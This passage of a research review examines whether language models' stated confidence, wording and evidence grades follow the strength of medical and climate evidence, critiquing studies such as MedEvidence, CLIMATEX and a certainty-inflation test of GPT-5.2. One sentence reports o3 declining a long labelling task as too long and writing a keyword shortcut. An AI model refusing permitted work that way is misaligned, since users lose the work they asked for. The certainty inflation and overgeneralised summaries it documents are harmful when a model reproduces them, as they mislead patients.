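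All these methods correct a separate confidence score and leave the model unchanged. A patient benefits only if the developer displays that score or uses it to decide which answers need a warning. The methods also need marked answers to questions like those users will ask, as Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody could mark answers about the stroke drug in pregnancy.

### Calibrated for every group, but blind to the evidence

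Suppose the questions from the opening example, half with strong evidence and half with weak, all concern people over 80. A model that always states 70% is calibrated for that group even though it ignores the evidence. If the same is true for every other group, the model is perfectly multicalibrated.

Adding certainty ratings to the list of groups, for example "people over 80, low certainty", would make the model's confidence follow the evidence only if its accuracy did. Calibration would require confidence to match accuracy at each level of certainty. A model might answer 85% of easy questions with low-certainty evidence correctly and only 75% of hard questions with high-certainty evidence. It would then have to be more confident where the evidence is weaker.

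Tracking measures also have to be calculated within each group. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on ten claims about middle-aged adults, eight of which have strong evidence, and 70% on ten claims about pregnant women, two of which have strong evidence. Across the 100 possible pairs of one strong and one weak claim, the model orders 80% correctly, counting ties as half, which looks like good tracking. But its confidence depends only on the group, so within each group the share is 50%, the same as for a model that always states the same confidence.

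A model's confidence can follow the evidence within each group and still differ between groups when the evidence is equally strong. If a model lowered its confidence by 20 points whenever the patient was a woman, it would still rank the claims about women correctly, and its slope for women would equal its slope for men. To detect this gap, a tester has to compare the model's confidence for men and women on the same claim, with equally strong evidence for both.

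## Do models answer more cautiously when the evidence is weaker?

Researchers have tested this by checking how firmly a model words its advice, which conclusion it chooses from a set of studies, and how its confidence changes when the evidence in the prompt gets weaker. In the most direct test, which looked at wording, GPT-5.2 usually gave the right recommendation on bowel polyps and bowel cancer, but it often stated weak recommendations as firmly as strong ones.

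### Firm advice on weak evidence

*Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses* (Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on all 59 recommendations from four guidelines of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The guideline panels had labelled each recommendation strong or weak and rated the quality of its evidence. For each recommendation, the researchers wrote a short patient case and asked the model what current guidelines would advise.

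Three specialists then judged each answer pass or fail on content and, separately, on wording, and the majority decided. An answer passed on content if it matched the guideline, and on wording if its firmness suited both the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence. For example, if a guideline weakly recommends a repeat colonoscopy after three years, "You should have another colonoscopy in three years" would pass on content but fail on wording, because the specialists counted "should" and "must" as too firm for a weak recommendation.

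| Recommendations | Number | Passed on content | Passed on wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 59 | 91.5% | 74.6% |
| High- or moderate-quality evidence | 41 | 92.7% | 90.2% |
| Low-quality evidence | 18 | 88.9% | 44.4% |
| Strong | 44 | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Weak | 15 | 93.3% | 33.3% |

The content was about equally good in every row, so an accuracy test would not have detected the problem. Maida and colleagues call this problem certainty inflation, the presentation of a weakly supported claim or a weak recommendation as firm.

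GPT-5.2's overall score of 74.6% (44 of 59 answers) is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always sounded firm would have scored the same if the specialists had judged wording only against the strength of the recommendation. Such a model would have passed on all 44 strong recommendations and failed on all 15 weak ones. GPT-5.2 did soften its advice some of the time, using suitably cautious wording for 5 of the 15 weak recommendations.

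It is harder to tell whether the quality of the evidence or the strength of the recommendation made the difference, because the two usually went together. There were only 17 exceptions: 10 strong recommendations with low-quality evidence and 7 weak ones with better evidence. The published counts can't be used to separate the two effects because they contradict one another. Of the 41 recommendations with better evidence, 37 passed on wording, and 31 of those 37 were strong. The other 6 must have been weak, yet the study reports only 5 passes among all the weak recommendations. An error of one or two answers would not remove gaps as large as those in the table, but it would greatly change the pass rate in a group of seven.

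The specialists also knew the official grades when they marked the answers. They needed the grades to apply the scoring rule, but a borderline phrase such as "is recommended" may sound too firm to someone who knows that the evidence is weak. Their almost perfect agreement (kappa 0.91) doesn't rule out bias, because all three knew the grades. One of them had also helped to write the patient cases. A safer method would have been to have people rate the firmness of each answer without seeing the grade, then compare the ratings with the grades.

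GPT-5.2 answered each question only once, and its answers can vary, so another run might have changed some of the marks. These weaknesses make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 46-point difference between better and low-quality evidence.

### Asking for careful wording

Maida and colleagues then gave GPT-5.2 the same 59 cases with a different prompt, in which they asked it to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence, and to adjust its wording to them. Answers that passed on wording rose from 44 to 56 (94.9%). Those that passed on content rose from 54 to 57, a difference that could be due to chance.

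With only three failures in total, GPT-5.2 must have used suitably firm wording for at least 41 of the 44 strong recommendations and suitably cautious wording for at least 12 of the 15 weak ones. It could not have done this by hedging everything, because it would then have failed on the strong recommendations. GPT-5.2 could therefore distinguish most of the strong recommendations from the weak ones, but it often didn't express the difference until prompted to.

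GPT-5.2 could have done this without assessing the evidence itself. Guidelines print the grade next to each recommendation, so a model that has learned the text, or looks it up, can repeat the panel's grade. That may be all a doctor who asks about polyps needs, but it would help the 84-year-old who asks about the stroke drug only if a panel had graded the evidence for people of that age.

Few patients would think to include such an instruction. Maida and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and suggest that developers could build the instruction into clinical tools or show the quality of the evidence separately from the advice.

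### Drawing a conclusion from the studies themselves

MedEvidence, a benchmark first released in 2025, tests how well models draw conclusions from studies when they have no panel's judgement to repeat. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) turned each of 284 findings from 100 Cochrane reviews into a question, such as whether the risk of cholera is higher, lower or the same after two doses of a vaccine compared with a placebo. They gave 25 models the studies the reviewers had used, as full articles where freely available and as abstracts otherwise. The models had to choose one of five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". An answer was right if it matched the reviewers' conclusion.

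The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%. Three clinicians who spent about ten minutes on each question averaged 72%, but they answered only 20 questions each, so the comparison is rough. When DeepSeek V3 wasn't given the studies, its accuracy fell to 32%, which shows it was using them and not just recalling the reviews.

Accuracy rose with each step up in the certainty of the evidence. It was lowest on questions whose right answer was "uncertain effect". Every model did badly on these, and the better models often chose "no difference" instead.

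For example, one question asked whether covid-19 infections were more or less common when pupils who had been in contact with a case took daily tests and stayed at school than when they isolated for ten days. A single trial had compared the two. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference". It relied on the trial's result for infections with symptoms, which ranged from 25% fewer with daily testing to 22% more, but the question was about all infections. All the other models also got this question wrong.

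The trial could not rule out a noticeable increase in infections with daily testing. A parent who read "no difference" would think that researchers had shown daily testing to be as safe as isolation.

### Why lower accuracy is not the same as misplaced confidence

Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism towards low-quality findings. The models' failure to choose "uncertain effect" supports this conclusion. The link between accuracy and certainty supports it much less, because the way the benchmark works would produce that link anyway.

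Cochrane reviewers mostly call an effect uncertain when they have rated the certainty of the evidence very low, so that is where "uncertain effect" tends to be the right answer. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right when the correct answer is definite and 10% when it is "uncertain effect", no matter how strong the evidence is. If "uncertain effect" is never the correct answer at high certainty but is correct for half the questions at very low certainty, the model's accuracy will fall from 70% to 40% only because the mix of correct answers changes.

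The right answer under the answer key is also "lower" whether the Cochrane reviewers wrote that a treatment "reduces" deaths or only that it "may reduce" them, which is the distinction that matters most for evidence tracking. For the invented stroke drug, the key would be "lower" both for middle-aged adults and for people over 80. A model would get full marks for choosing "lower" for both groups without expressing any doubt, but would lose a point for being slightly too cautious if it chose "uncertain effect" for the older group.

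MedEvidence doesn't measure confidence either, so a model that is 55% sure of "lower" gets the same score as one that is 99% sure. A tester could use only the questions whose right answer is "lower", ask the model how confident it is in each answer, and check whether that confidence falls as the reviewers' certainty falls.

### A more detailed prompt that did not help

Polzak and colleagues also wrote an expert-guided prompt to help the models judge the evidence. They told the model that it was a Cochrane reviewer and asked it to summarise each study's design and participants, assign a grade from a table of evidence levels, and then answer the question from its summaries.

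Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models but made several of the best ones worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

This result is less damning because the table of evidence levels was a poor guide to Cochrane's ratings. It ranked studies mainly by type, with randomised trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Most of the studies in MedEvidence are randomised trials, so the table would often have given similar grades to evidence that the Cochrane reviewers rated very differently. It also gave no way to lower a grade when the participants differed from the people in the question. DeepSeek V3 worked from summaries, which may have left out details it needed. A prompt that took a model through GRADE's steps might do better.

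Other attempts to raise the scores had mixed results. Showing the models a few solved examples raised some models' scores but slightly lowered DeepSeek V3's. Models with extra medical training scored no higher than the general models they were built from, and often scored lower. Reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, did not consistently score higher than ordinary ones.

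The 25 models date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. There is some evidence that progress on this kind of question was slow at first. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found that GPT-5 beat the much older GPT-4o mini by only 2% to 6% on another set of questions drawn from systematic reviews. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model either, so this result is little evidence about the systems people use in late 2026.

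A newer benchmark could avoid the problem of the missing "may". Princeton CITP's *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* describes SciConBench, which has about 9,110 questions paired with conclusions from Cochrane reviews. The model has to search the web and write a paragraph, so a marker can check whether its wording is as cautious as the reviewers'.

### Changing the evidence in the prompt

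A tester can measure confidence more directly by keeping the question the same and varying the strength of the evidence given with it. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) did this with general science questions and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

A language model generated pairs of short passages for each question. Both passages in a pair contained the right answer, but one was more reliable. It might cite a respected institution while the other cited an anonymous online post, or describe a controlled experiment while the other gave an eyewitness account. Other pairs differed in how recent or how detailed the evidence was.

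Kim and colleagues measured confidence in three ways. Stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers were both higher with the more reliable passages, while token probability showed no clear change. If reliability made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least as large as those observed about 1.5% of the time for stated confidence, 4% for agreement and 76% for token probability.

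This is likely because token probability depends on how easily the model can find an answer in the passage, and both passages contained the same answer. Stated confidence can also change with words such as "anonymous". A related experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this explanation. The table shows GPT-4o's average confidence on the science questions after it read different kinds of passage.

| Passage in the prompt | Stated confidence | Agreement | Token probability |
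|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 87% | 62% |
| Sound explanation | 99% | 97% | 80% |
| Right answer reached by a guess or vague memory | 90% | 96% | 83% |
| Sound explanation plus sentences that contradict it | 98% | 97% | 81% |
| Explanation of something else | 86% | 85% | 57% |

When the passage contained the right answer but supported it only with guesswork, GPT-4o's stated confidence was no higher than with no passage, which is sensible. But its repeated answers and token probabilities changed almost as if the passage had given a sound explanation. A tester who treated token probability as the model's real confidence would conclude that GPT-4o couldn't distinguish guesswork from a sound explanation.

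Contradictions had almost no effect on any of the three measures. This is a serious gap because, under GRADE, unexplained disagreement between studies is a reason to lower the certainty of the evidence. Nazzal (2026) found a similar problem in medical cases: the model's stated confidence fell when patient information was missing, but it did not respond appropriately when the findings pointed in different directions.

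The results on stated confidence in these experiments are encouraging, but they have two limits. More reliable passages did not consistently lead to more right answers, so better accuracy did not always justify the extra confidence. The passages also included statements of how reliable they were. A report of a small trial in people over 80 doesn't include a statement that its evidence is weak, so the reader has to work that out from the numbers.

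### Trials of bowling balls

Giving a model evidence can also remove doubt it would otherwise have expressed. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 MedEvidence questions that had a definite answer and replaced the treatment in both the question and the trial reports. The replacement was a made-up word such as "blirbex", an unrelated medical treatment, an object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Everything else in the reports stayed the same. Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, then had to say what effect the "treatment" had, and could answer "uncertain".

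When asked about a replacement for the original treatment, the models chose "uncertain" less often with the reports than with the question alone. With the reports, they mostly gave the answer that had been right for the original treatment, even when the reports were about a bowling ball. In one open model, adding the reports reduced the probability of "uncertain" to almost zero before the model began its answer.

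A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped only a little. On average, no model chose "uncertain" as much as 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the real treatments. Some models tried to make sense of the absurd replacements, and one suggested that "SIM card" might refer to a flat, absorbable material. In two small models, even an explicit warning that the evidence was implausible or dangerous had only a slight effect.

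Following the reports is sometimes reasonable. "Blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, and a model that refused to learn from trials of unfamiliar drugs would be useless. A model may also treat the question as a reading exercise about what the reports found. Mo and colleagues accept that it is unclear when a model should follow a report. But a doctor who read that bowling balls cure an infection would question the report before passing on its conclusion.

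The experiment shows that the mere presence of trial reports can make a model answer confidently when it would otherwise express doubt. It does not compare weak evidence with strong evidence, since the trials had the same size and design before and after the replacement. A chatbot that searches the web and finds the single small trial of the stroke drug in people over 80 may report the result as settled, when it would have been more cautious without the search.

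When the models had only the question, they expressed uncertainty less often if they answered in free text than if they chose from a list of options that included "uncertain". People who ask a chatbot about a treatment don't normally give it such a list.

### Wording, answers and confidence

In the two attempts to make models more careful about research evidence, a single instruction nearly eliminated GPT-5.2's unsuitable wording, but a much longer one did not make models better at judging the studies in MedEvidence. The attempts used different models and scoring, but the tasks also differed. The endoscopy recommendations already had evidence grades, and the model only had to reflect them in its wording. In MedEvidence, the model had to work out from the trial reports how far to trust them. Kim and colleagues' passages were more like the endoscopy guidelines, because they contained plain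 signs of how reliable they were.

This suggests that models can adjust their wording or stated confidence when they have a clear sign of how strong the evidence is, but do much worse when they must judge its strength themselves. This explanation is tentative, because the warnings in the bowling-ball experiment were also clear signs and barely worked, although only small models received them. Models may also struggle partly with expressing the strength of the evidence. Tayebi Arasteh could recover the grade of a clinical claim from open models' internal activity, but the same models did no better than chance when asked to name the grade.

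The experiments can't be combined to show whether confidence follows the evidence, because each measured a different part of the answer. Maida and colleagues scored wording, Polzak and colleagues scored the conclusion, and Kim and colleagues recorded confidence without using published research. A model could choose "lower" for the 84-year-old, write that the drug "may" lower the risk, and still report the same 90% confidence as for the 55-year-old. That answer would be correct on MedEvidence, and the endoscopy specialists would probably approve of its wording, but it would fail a test of stated confidence.

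None of these experiments tested models on the same treatment in two patient groups for which the amount of evidence differed, so they can't show whether GPT-5.2 would give the 84-year-old a more cautious answer than the 55-year-old. They also can't show whether a model even detects that a finding comes from people unlike the person asking.

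## Can models say how strong the evidence is?

A chatbot's wording may not show a patient how much research supports an answer, but the patient could ask it to rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. To answer correctly, a model has to recall a rating that experts have published or work one out. Researchers have tested this with medical claims, climate findings and possible causes of cancer. The models mostly did poorly, but some tests had unreliable labels, and models could pass others by looking up the answer.

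### Reading a grade from inside a model

In June 2026, Tayebi Arasteh tested 22 open models, including general, medical and reasoning models. They ranged in size from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The test used 20,611 medical claims, each with one of four evidence grades, and compared two ways of getting the grade from a model.

One method used the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers. Tayebi Arasteh recorded these numbers at the last token of each claim and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from them. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It learned the weights from 14,425 graded claims and was tested on 3,093 others.

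The other way was to ask the model to rate the strength of the evidence behind the claim and reply with one of the four grades. A second version of the prompt included eight graded examples.

For the median model, the classifier chose the right grade about 47% of the time. The models' stated grades were right 22.2% of the time without examples and 21.8% with them, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. The stated grades also had almost no rank correlation with the official grades (−0.03 without examples and 0.08 with them), compared with 0.34 for the classifier. The results without examples exclude six models that gave nearly every claim the same grade or did not answer in the required format.

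The control experiments in Tayebi Arasteh's study give little support to its conclusion that models carry a signal of evidence strength that they don't express. If that conclusion were right, developers would only have to teach models to express the signal.

### Counting words works better

For one control, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier only on counts of the words and short strings of letters in each claim. Its AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.79, compared with a median of 0.72 for the classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Combining the counts with that activity did not improve on the counts alone for any of the 22 models. After the study controlled for the count-based predictions, the correlation between the internal signal and the grade fell to 0.11 and was not statistically significant for any model.

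The internal signal outperformed a classifier that used only a claim's length, its hedging words and how common its vocabulary was, so it contained information beyond those three features. But it was clearest in the smallest model and weakest in the reasoning models, which would be odd if it reflected medical judgement.

The classifiers also failed to carry over from one grading system to another. When they learned from two systems and then graded claims from a third, their AUROC was 0.52, about the same as with shuffled labels. On new medical topics, their AUROC ranged from 0.39 for excessive alcohol use to a perfect 1.00 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest scores to topics whose claims came from a single source, which the classifiers could recognise.

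These controls undermine the idea that the models "know" how strong the evidence is. Suppose claims that mention a placebo tend to have higher grades. Someone with no medical training could learn this and guess grades better than chance without assessing any trials. A classifier can pick up the same pattern from a model's activity, because that activity has to carry information about the words the model is processing. The classifier's success therefore doesn't show that the model has judged the evidence.

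The comparison between 47% and 22.2% was also uneven. The classifiers were trained on more than 14,000 labelled claims, while the models were given eight examples or none. A classifier could learn from its training how common each grade was, and nearly half the test claims were "low". Always answering "low" would have scored 48.5%, more than the median classifier.

Tayebi Arasteh also altered the internal activity of six of the models in the direction associated with stronger or weaker evidence. This changed the certainty the models expressed no more than a random alteration did. The result fits the view that the models weren't using the signal when they wrote their answers, although such alterations are often unreliable.

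### Flagging weak claims

A signal based on vocabulary could still help decide which claims a doctor should check. Tayebi Arasteh trained classifiers to separate claims graded low or very low from those graded moderate or high, and the median AUROC was 0.69.

The median accuracy of these flags was 70.6%. Flagging every claim would have been right more often, because about 73% of the test claims were weak. AUROC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on this imbalance. It suggests that the flags would somewhat help a reviewer who had time to check only a few claims. But a program that reads only the text does about as well, as the study acknowledges, and either might fail on claims written in a different style.

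### What the labels measure

The grades came from four sources, and the study fitted them all to one scale.

| Source | Graded claims | How the study assigned the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Database of trial reports | 19,870 | By rank on an automated quality score: top quarter moderate, middle half low, bottom quarter very low |
| Practices that later trials overturned | 395 | High, for the support they seemed to have beforehand |
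| Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel on public health programmes | 224 | Strong findings high, other findings for or against a programme moderate, insufficient evidence low |
| USPSTF | 122 | A high, B moderate, C low, D and I very low |

The database supplied 96% of the graded claims. According to *Trialstreamer*, the paper that describes the database, a program estimates each trial's risk of bias from the abstract alone. The program was trained on 57,144 abstracts of trials that people had assessed for Cochrane reviews. Its estimates were meant to help rank search results, whereas an earlier version that read whole articles was meant to support systematic reviews.

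Most trials scored well, and fixed cut-offs would have put nearly all of them in the same grade, so Tayebi Arasteh graded them by rank. A trial with sound methods could therefore be graded "very low" because three quarters of the others scored higher. The score also covers only risk of bias, the first of GRADE's five problems. It doesn't reflect whether the trial was large enough, whether other trials agreed with it or whether it enrolled the right people.

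The models didn't see the abstract either, only a short statement of the result. The study's example of a "very low" claim is that polished surfaces were insignificantly rougher than glazed ones. No expert could tell from that sentence how the researchers had randomised the samples. A careful rater would probably give most findings from single trials a similar grade, and those grades would also barely correlate with the labels.

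The labels may explain why counting words worked so well. A program produced most of them from abstracts, and the claims came from the same trial reports, so a second program that counts words could partly reproduce the first program's labeling patterns.

The "high" grade has a different weakness. Of the 513 claims with this grade, 395 describe both a practice and the later trial that overturned it. One, for example, describes a study of more than 53,000 households in Sri Lanka, in which lockable boxes for pesticides did not reduce poisonings, and ends by calling the result a reversal. The median length of these entries is 130 words, compared with 22 for claims from the trial database, and a classifier can recognise them without judging any evidence. If it did so perfectly, its average AUROC for the other three grades would be just over 0.6, close to the median of 0.60 that Tayebi Arasteh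 found when testing within a single source.

The USPSTF grades are more obviously mislabelled. The study put D and I in "very low" and C in "low", although USPSTF's *Grade Definitions* requires at least moderate certainty for both C and D. One of the study's D claims concerns screening for genital herpes. A model that rated the evidence on this as moderate would lose a mark, even though its answer was consistent with the panel's.

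Only 26 claims have a C or a D, so these errors barely affect the 22.2%. They matter more for the test of whether the signal transfers between the three grading systems, one of which is the USPSTF's. A finding of insufficient evidence is labelled "low" if it comes from one panel and "very low" if it comes from the other. Even a perfect judge of evidence would score lower when moving between scales with such inconsistent labels, so the AUROC of 0.52 may partly reflect the labelling.

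The chance-level answers therefore can't show that the models are unable to grade evidence. But one sign of a real failing doesn't depend on the labels being right. Without examples, the models correctly identified "moderate" claims more often than the classifier did, but did far worse on "high" ones. With eight examples, this pattern reversed. The claims were the same both times, so the most likely explanation is that the models tended towards one answer, and the prompt changed which one.

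None of the 22 models was a leading system of 2026. Researchers can read internal activity only in open models, but they can ask any chatbot for a grade, so the grading half of the experiment would be easy to repeat on the models that patients and doctors use.

### Climate findings with the label removed

Climate science offers better labels because the experts who assessed the evidence assigned them directly. IPCC reports often give a confidence level in brackets after a finding. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 such sentences from three reports, removed the labels and asked models to restore them. The test set had 300 statements: 50 rated low confidence, 100 medium, 100 high and 50 very high. There were almost no "very low" findings to include.

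The best model, GPT-4, got 47.0% of the labels right when its prompt included four examples. Three volunteers with no training in climate science got 36.2% right, and always answering "high" would have scored 33%. The table shows the average answer for the statements at each level, with the levels numbered from 0 (low) to 3 (very high).

| IPCC's level | Correct score | GPT-4's average | Volunteers' average |
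|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

GPT-4's confidence ratings rose with the IPCC's, but only about a third as fast as they should have. It rated only 5 of the 50 low-confidence statements as low, and its average rating for all 50 was medium.

GPT-4 was overconfident about low and medium statements, as Lacombe and colleagues say, but it was about equally underconfident about the "very high" ones. Random guesses would average 1.5 for every level and show the same two errors, only larger. Over the whole test, GPT-4's average was only 0.08 above the correct one, so its main problem was that it could not tell the levels apart.

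Some of its success may have come from memory. The older GPT-3.5 distinguished the levels about twice as well in the report published before its training data ended as in the two published later. The reports cover different subjects, so this is only suggestive.

Two years later, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) repeated the test with newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without web search, scored 48.7%, hardly more than GPT-4 in 2023. Nearly all the models were now overconfident on average, not just on the low and medium statements. GPT-4o's ratings were 0.28 of a level too high, Llama 3 70B's were 0.44 too high, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were only 0.07 too high.

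A much smaller language model trained on the other labelled statements scored 53.7%, better than any of the large ones without search. As with the medical claims, training on the labels helped more than size. Wording alone was also enough to rate many statements correctly. When OpenAI's o3 received all 300 statements at once, it first declined because the task was too long, then wrote a short program that looked for certain words. The program rated statements containing "very likely" as high and those containing "suggest" as medium, and it got 40.7% right.

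### Does longer reasoning help?

Lacombe and colleagues also varied how much Gemini 2.5 Flash could reason before it answered. It restored 41.7% of the climate labels with no reasoning and 45.0% with up to about 200 tokens of reasoning. Accuracy then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. Its ratings also rose, from an average of 6% above the experts' with no reasoning to 21% above with 384 tokens.

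They ran the same experiment with the 1,053 substances and exposures that IARC has classified since 1971, asking the model to name the group for each. Accuracy was 66.9% without reasoning and about 62% with it. Reasoning also more than doubled the model's overconfidence, from about 16% to 36%. The overconfidence figures treat IARC's groups as ordered levels of confidence, but Group 3 doesn't fit that order because it includes both coffee, which is well studied, and chemicals that hardly anyone has studied. IARC also publishes the full list of its classifications, so the test may measure memory more than judgement.

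The experiment by Lacombe and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that longer reasoning helps with this task, but only modest evidence that it does harm. They conclude more strongly that more reasoning consistently impairs calibration. The results come from one model, and with 300 climate statements, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. The highest and lowest scores are also the extremes of many settings, so part of the gap between them could be due to chance. On the climate statements, the longest reasoning did no worse than no reasoning.

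Reasoning may be more useful when a model has evidence to reason about. *Can Reasoning LLMs Synthesize Complex Climate Statements?* (Lu, 2025) tested three models on 612 conclusions from the same IPCC reports. The models chose low, medium or high confidence for each conclusion, either after reading the paragraphs of evidence that led up to it or with only the conclusion, the section it came from and definitions of the levels.

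| Model | Right with the evidence | Right without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 66% | 57% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 41% |

Without the evidence, even the reasoning models barely beat the 55% that always answering "high" would have scored. With the evidence, they did clearly better than GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, because Lu compared different models, which may differ in many ways besides how long they reason.

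The evidence improved accuracy by 7 to 17 percentage points. The test was favourable because the paragraphs were summaries by IPCC authors, who had already interpreted the research and noted where studies disagreed. A model reading the original studies would have to find those disagreements itself.

### Did search find the evidence or the answer?

In the 2025 study, letting models search the web raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as a sign that models lack access to the right evidence more than the ability to reason about it.

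A simpler explanation is that the models found the labels. The test statements are sentences from public reports, some lightly edited, and the reports print the correct label in brackets after each one, so searching for a sentence could turn up its label. The researchers had also put the labelled dataset online. They don't report checking whether the pages the models retrieved contained the labels.

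Lu's results make the simpler explanation, that the models copied an answer, more likely. Models that read the IPCC's own summary of the evidence got at most 66% right when choosing among three levels. It would be surprising if evidence from a web search took other models to 89% on the harder task of choosing among four. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also scored almost the same with search, as expected if both were copying. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro also agreed with the experts more closely than experts usually agree with one another. Its kappa was 0.86, while the experienced GRADE raters studied by Hartling and colleagues reached at most 0.44 on the overall rating.

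Researchers could settle the question by blocking the IPCC's reports and every page that quotes them, or by testing models on findings from a report that has not yet been published. If accuracy stayed near 89%, the models would have to be judging the evidence.

When someone asks about climate change, a model can look up the IPCC's rating of the evidence, which is what a careful answer should convey. But some evidence has no rating to look up. To answer the 84-year-old who asks about the stroke drug, a model might have to find the small trial in people over 80 and judge the strength of its evidence itself.

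### Newer models

The published results on the climate statements appear to stop at models from 2025. In *LLMs Performance Evaluation* (2025), the best of the four OpenAI models tested, GPT-4.5-preview, scored 51.3%. Models have advanced a great deal since, so these scores are a poor guide to what the leading systems of late 2026 could do.

Slightly newer evidence covers a smaller task, judging the quality of a single study from its text. *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks* had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 160 research abstracts. The models agreed well with one another but only moderately with human experts, and they were much less reliable on the more subjective criteria.

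*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with human raters on 1,423 articles. Agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, depending on the aspect of the study being rated. It was generally lowest on how researchers had chosen their participants, whether their measurements were valid and how they had analysed the data, all of which matter when deciding how far to trust a result.

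Researchers have also used models to rate trials' risk of bias. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the models' overall judgements matched those in Cochrane reviews 57.5% of the time for one kind of question and 70% for another. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found that the model's agreement with human reviewers was clearly better than chance. It was higher than the agreement between some pairs of human reviewers, but below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach.

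These scores are far better than the chance-level grades that Tayebi Arasteh recorded, even though some of the models are just as old. The main difference is that these models were given a description of the study, while Tayebi Arasteh's were given little more than its result. To grade a whole body of evidence, a model would have to make such judgements about every study, combine them, and decide whether the participants were similar enough to the person asking.

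## Do models respect the limits of evidence about particular groups?

A model can ignore the limits of the evidence about a group, or it can respond differently depending on a patient's identity even when the evidence is the same. Researchers have measured the second failure fairly directly by adding one sentence about a patient to an exam question. The evidence on the first is weaker because most of it is about how often models drop details from a summary or overstate a guideline.

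### Summaries that drop the details

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries by ten models of abstracts and articles from leading journals. Two experts marked a text as generalised if it reported a result in any of these forms:

- as a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no number or word such as "many" (for example, "parental warmth is protective")
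- in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people in the study
- as advice, such as a recommendation to use a treatment

Of the 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one, for each way the researchers worded the request.

| Model | Plain request | Work step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
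|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

After subtracting the original 20, the first three models show an excess of 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. Across all models, asking for a summary without inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion.

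Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries experts wrote for doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries.

These rates don't show how often a model applies a finding to people it doesn't cover. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population the same. The experts still counted the change of tense as an overgeneralisation.

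In another case, the model did change the population. A trial had compared two drugs for preventing blood clots in people having a hip or knee replaced because of osteoarthritis. Llama 3.3 left out the osteoarthritis, so its conclusion also covered people who needed a new hip after a fracture. Stretching a finding about one population to a wider one is called scope inflation. The scoring counts it the same as DeepSeek's change of tense.

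The scoring can also miss claims that are broader than the evidence. Suppose an abstract reports that the stroke drug reduced strokes in adults aged 45 to 65. A summary that reads "the drug reduced strokes" omits the ages but would pass because it is in the past tense. A summary that reads "the drug may reduce strokes in people over 80" would fail, although it uses the wording that GRADE recommends for low-certainty evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but they measured how closely a summary kept to its source, not whether the evidence supported each generalisation.

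These models date from 2025 or earlier, but some evidence suggests that a newer one also favours broad statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, while the human respondents clearly disliked them. The models in that study also rated scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did.

### Claims checked against guidelines

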